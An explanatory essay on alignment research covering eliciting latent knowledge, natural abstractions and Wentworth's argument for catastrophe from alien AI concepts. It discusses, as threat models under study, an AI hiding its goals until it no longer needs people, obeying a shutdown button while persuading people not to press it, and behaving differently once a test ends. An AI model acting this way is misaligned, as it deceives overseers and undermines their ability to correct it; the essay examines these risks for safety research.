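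The AI includes a predictor, which takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A planner then looks for actions that lead to good footage. But a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras, and the footage would still look perfect after the diamond was gone. The predictor might represent the theft internally, since it has to work out what the thief will do to predict the footage.

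To get at this information, builders train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A direct translator answers according to what the predictor's state represents about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what the footage will show and answers as a person watching it would.

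*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the difference using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The predictor and the human each have their own Bayes net. A direct translator maps the predictor's hidden variables, such as the position of the diamond, onto the human's. A human simulator translates only the observations, then uses the human's Bayes net to guess the hidden variables.

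Let z be the predictor's internal state and v(z) the footage it predicts. If T is the direct translator and H is the human simulator, then in every training case

T(z) = H(v(z)),

because people judged these cases correctly. Both reporters therefore get the same training score, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Mistakes in the data are worse, because they favour the human simulator. If pictures fooled the people who labelled three of 10,000 cases, the human simulator would match all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,997.

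Builders could try to favour the direct translator in other ways, such as preferring the simpler reporter. This would work if the predictor had a concept of a diamond much like ours, because the translation would be short. But if the predictor is large and its concepts are unlike ours, a reporter that imitates a person may be simpler than one that translates.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator's answers depend on facts that the footage doesn't show. But a human simulator could also vary its answers, by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. It would then get the reward without reporting the facts represented in the predictor's state.

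### Can a method extend human concepts by itself?

One objection to this project starts by supposing that it succeeds. The critics imagine an automatic method that finds human concepts inside any suitable predictor, using only a limited set of easy questions that people have answered. They require each reporter it produces to be conservative, meaning it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and helpful, meaning it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

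If a reporter meets both conditions, its new answers are reliable, so the builders can add them to the easy set and run the method again. This gives a growing series of sets,

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

If they can always find a suitable predictor for the next round, this series can stop only when it covers every case. They would then have used a few easy questions to produce a reporter that could apply our concepts to any situation.

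The critics find this hard to believe, because how we extend a concept to a new situation depends on what we care about. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Its organs all work and a vet finds nothing wrong, but the molecules in ordinary food no longer fit those in its body, so it starves. We wouldn't want an AI to count this dog as healthy. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be just as good as the original. It is unclear how the method could identify which of these changes matters to us, because facts about ordinary dogs and diamonds don't include that information.

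The critics found no formal contradiction, so they haven't proved that such a method is impossible. They also didn't show that repeating the method would eventually cover every case. One reply is that a reporter could answer "unclear" when a concept stops applying, and the planner could avoid such situations. For example, people can't label every case in which a thief uses a picture, but there is no doubt about what it means for the diamond to be missing. The critics respond that an AI would need to know something about our values to recognize when to stop. It would need to know, for instance, that turning a dog around is harmless but turning it into its mirror image is not.

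The reply still seems strong for limited uses, because a very cautious reporter could refuse to answer questions about anything unusual, which would make it less useful but not less safe. Christiano, in a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argues that even a method that works only when it is fairly obvious what the model knows and how to explain it to a person would bring us much closer to using powerful AI safely.

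Researchers are still far from a general solution. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that nobody has a surefire way to find out what a model believes. A directory of AI safety research estimates that the *Natural Abstractions* agenda has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers. In the December 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold, but he hasn't found the next one. The theory describes which information an AI's summaries should contain, but not how a network stores it or what laws connect the summaries. He would also like to learn how networks store patterns and then use that knowledge to read natural abstractions from trained networks.

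Researchers have built some practical tools without such a theory. The J-space method, for example, can reveal unspoken steps in Claude's reasoning and describe them in human words, but those words may not keep their usual meanings in cases that people can't check.

### From alien concepts to catastrophe

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth also explains why he would expect disaster if natural abstraction failed. His argument has five main steps:

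1. People will build AIs that pursue goals with superhuman skill. These AIs will be so powerful that people can't bargain with them.
2. Their concepts will be so alien that they can't faithfully and robustly represent human ones.
3. Builders therefore can't give them human values or make them follow instructions robustly. Even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something cheaper that fitted it. Interpretability would provide only rough clues that fail in new situations.
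4. More powerful AIs will have even more alien concepts, so the problem won't get easier with time.
5. When such an AI changes the world enough, its concepts will stop matching ours even roughly, and we will die.

He adds that the AI would realize its goals were bound to diverge from ours and would have reason to hide this until it no longer needed us.

If natural abstraction basically fails, Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right that it fails, so these figures imply a risk of about 10–20% from that failure alone. His total estimate would have to include the other ways alignment could fail.

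The second step is the oversimplified version, and Wentworth's real worry is a very long translation that builders would need great precision to instil. If a translation had 1,000 independent parts and builders got each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting them all right would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Each part of a million-part translation would need about a 99.99999% chance of being right for the whole translation to have a 90% chance of containing no mistakes.

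This calculation assumes that any mistake is fatal, but in the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that approximation by itself is harmless. Suppose U(x) is how good a plan x is for people, V(x) is the AI's estimate of this, and the two never differ by more than ε. The AI chooses the plan x that it rates highest, although y would be best for people. Then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

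If the AI's ratings are never wrong by more than two points out of 100, the plan it rates highest is at most four points worse than the best one. The danger comes from plans the AI badly misjudges, like the unbearable chair that scored 99 for comfort. Wentworth's example is a Soviet factory that made useless nails, huge numbers of tiny ones when planners counted them and a few big ones when planners weighed them. A translation can therefore be safe despite many small errors, as long as it has no large ones among the plans the AI might consider. This is easier to achieve than a perfect translation, but very hard to check when the AI considers plans nobody has thought of.

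### Testing the argument

Wentworth supports the first step by pointing out that many researchers openly intend to build such AIs. This is good evidence that someone will try, but weaker evidence that people will have no chance to correct the first such AIs, which might be only slightly more capable than their predecessors.

One objection to the second step is that an AI could predict human judgements without sharing human concepts. It could simulate a person thinking about a plan for a long time and check her conclusion. An AI that can do this has a way to represent what people mean by "harm" or "human", even if it never uses these concepts in its own reasoning. It would also notice where its own judgements differed from ours.

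The usual reply is again that an AI can predict what people want without caring about it. You can predict that your neighbour would be delighted if you gave him $10,000, but he has no way of making you want to do it. People who give this reply accept that the AI can represent human concepts indirectly, so the remaining problem is mainly how to aim the AI's goals at those concepts.

Builders might then try to give the AI the goal of doing what it predicts people would approve of. This has the same problem as the human simulator, because people might approve of a plan only because the footage looks good. Having the AI predict what people would say after years of study with all the facts would be better, but builders would have to specify those conditions in a way the AI couldn't exploit.

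The objection also weakens the fourth step. As an AI improves, it may abandon human concepts in its own thinking and still get better at predicting how people use them, so the translation could become more accurate.

The second step is also in some tension with the idea that the AI would hide its intentions. To deceive people for years, the AI would have to predict what they would notice, believe and find suspicious. An AI that was good at this would have a detailed model of human concepts, so the most extreme version of the argument is unlikely to apply to it. The version with a long translation still could, because an AI with an accurate model of people wouldn't necessarily use it to choose its goals.

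### What options would remain

Even if human values couldn't be translated into an AI's concepts, corrigibility might be simple enough to translate. Wentworth mentions this as one of Yudkowsky's hopes. But Yudkowsky classes corrigibility as heavily reflective, like human values, so he has reason to expect a poor match between the AI's concept and ours here too. An AI might obey a shutdown button and still persuade everyone not to press it. To rule this out, its builders would have to convey what counts as unfair persuasion.

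An AI that builds successors might want to be able to correct them, whatever its other concepts are. It might then have its own concept of a successor that accepts correction, and people could ask it to treat them as it would want such a successor to treat it. This is speculative, since an AI that trusted its own designs might never need that concept.

Another option is to base AGI on the human brain. An accurate simulation of a brain should have human concepts from the start. Less directly, builders could copy some of the brain's design. Steven Byrnes argues in the new version of *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* that most of the cortex learns from scratch, while older parts of the brain supply the drives behind human motives, including social ones. He thinks AIs built this way would have explicit reward functions, and alignment would depend heavily on how people designed them. A brain-like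 design would make an AI more likely to have concepts like love and humour, but wouldn't by itself make them the AI's goals.

People could also avoid building powerful agents with open-ended goals. The argument for catastrophe doesn't apply in the same way to a system that only predicts protein shapes. Its concepts may be completely alien, but chemists can check its predictions in a laboratory. If nobody could find a safe way to build superhuman agents, the remaining option would be not to build them. Wentworth's first step assumes that somebody will build them, so preventing this would require an agreement that enough developers kept.

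### Does behaviour matter more than ontology?

Some people think developers should worry less about an AI's concepts and more about what it does. On this view, developers would reward good behaviour in training, test the AI in as many situations as possible, and retrain it when something goes wrong. Airlines choose pilots in a similar way, without investigating how their brains represent altitude.

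The success of chatbots supports this view. They usually follow instructions as people mean them, and developers achieved this without first finding the concept of an instruction inside the model. If training on behaviour keeps working as AIs become more capable, it may not matter much whether they share human concepts.

An AI's concepts affect what it learns from rewards and training examples. For example, models trained on insecure code sometimes became malicious in other ways, but not when the examples presented the code as educational. In the shared outcome, a model rewarded for honesty has a good chance of learning something like honesty. In the unrelated outcome, it may instead learn a rule that is just as simple in its own concepts but matches honesty only in the cases developers tried.

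Behaviour is also hard to judge in the cases that matter most. Developers can't use it to tell a direct translator from a human simulator on questions they can't answer themselves, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently once the test is over. Training on behaviour is therefore most reliable when people can see the results of an AI's actions and undo its mistakes. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice, but it has far less room for error with an AI that runs a power grid, and would want some evidence about how that AI makes decisions before giving it control.
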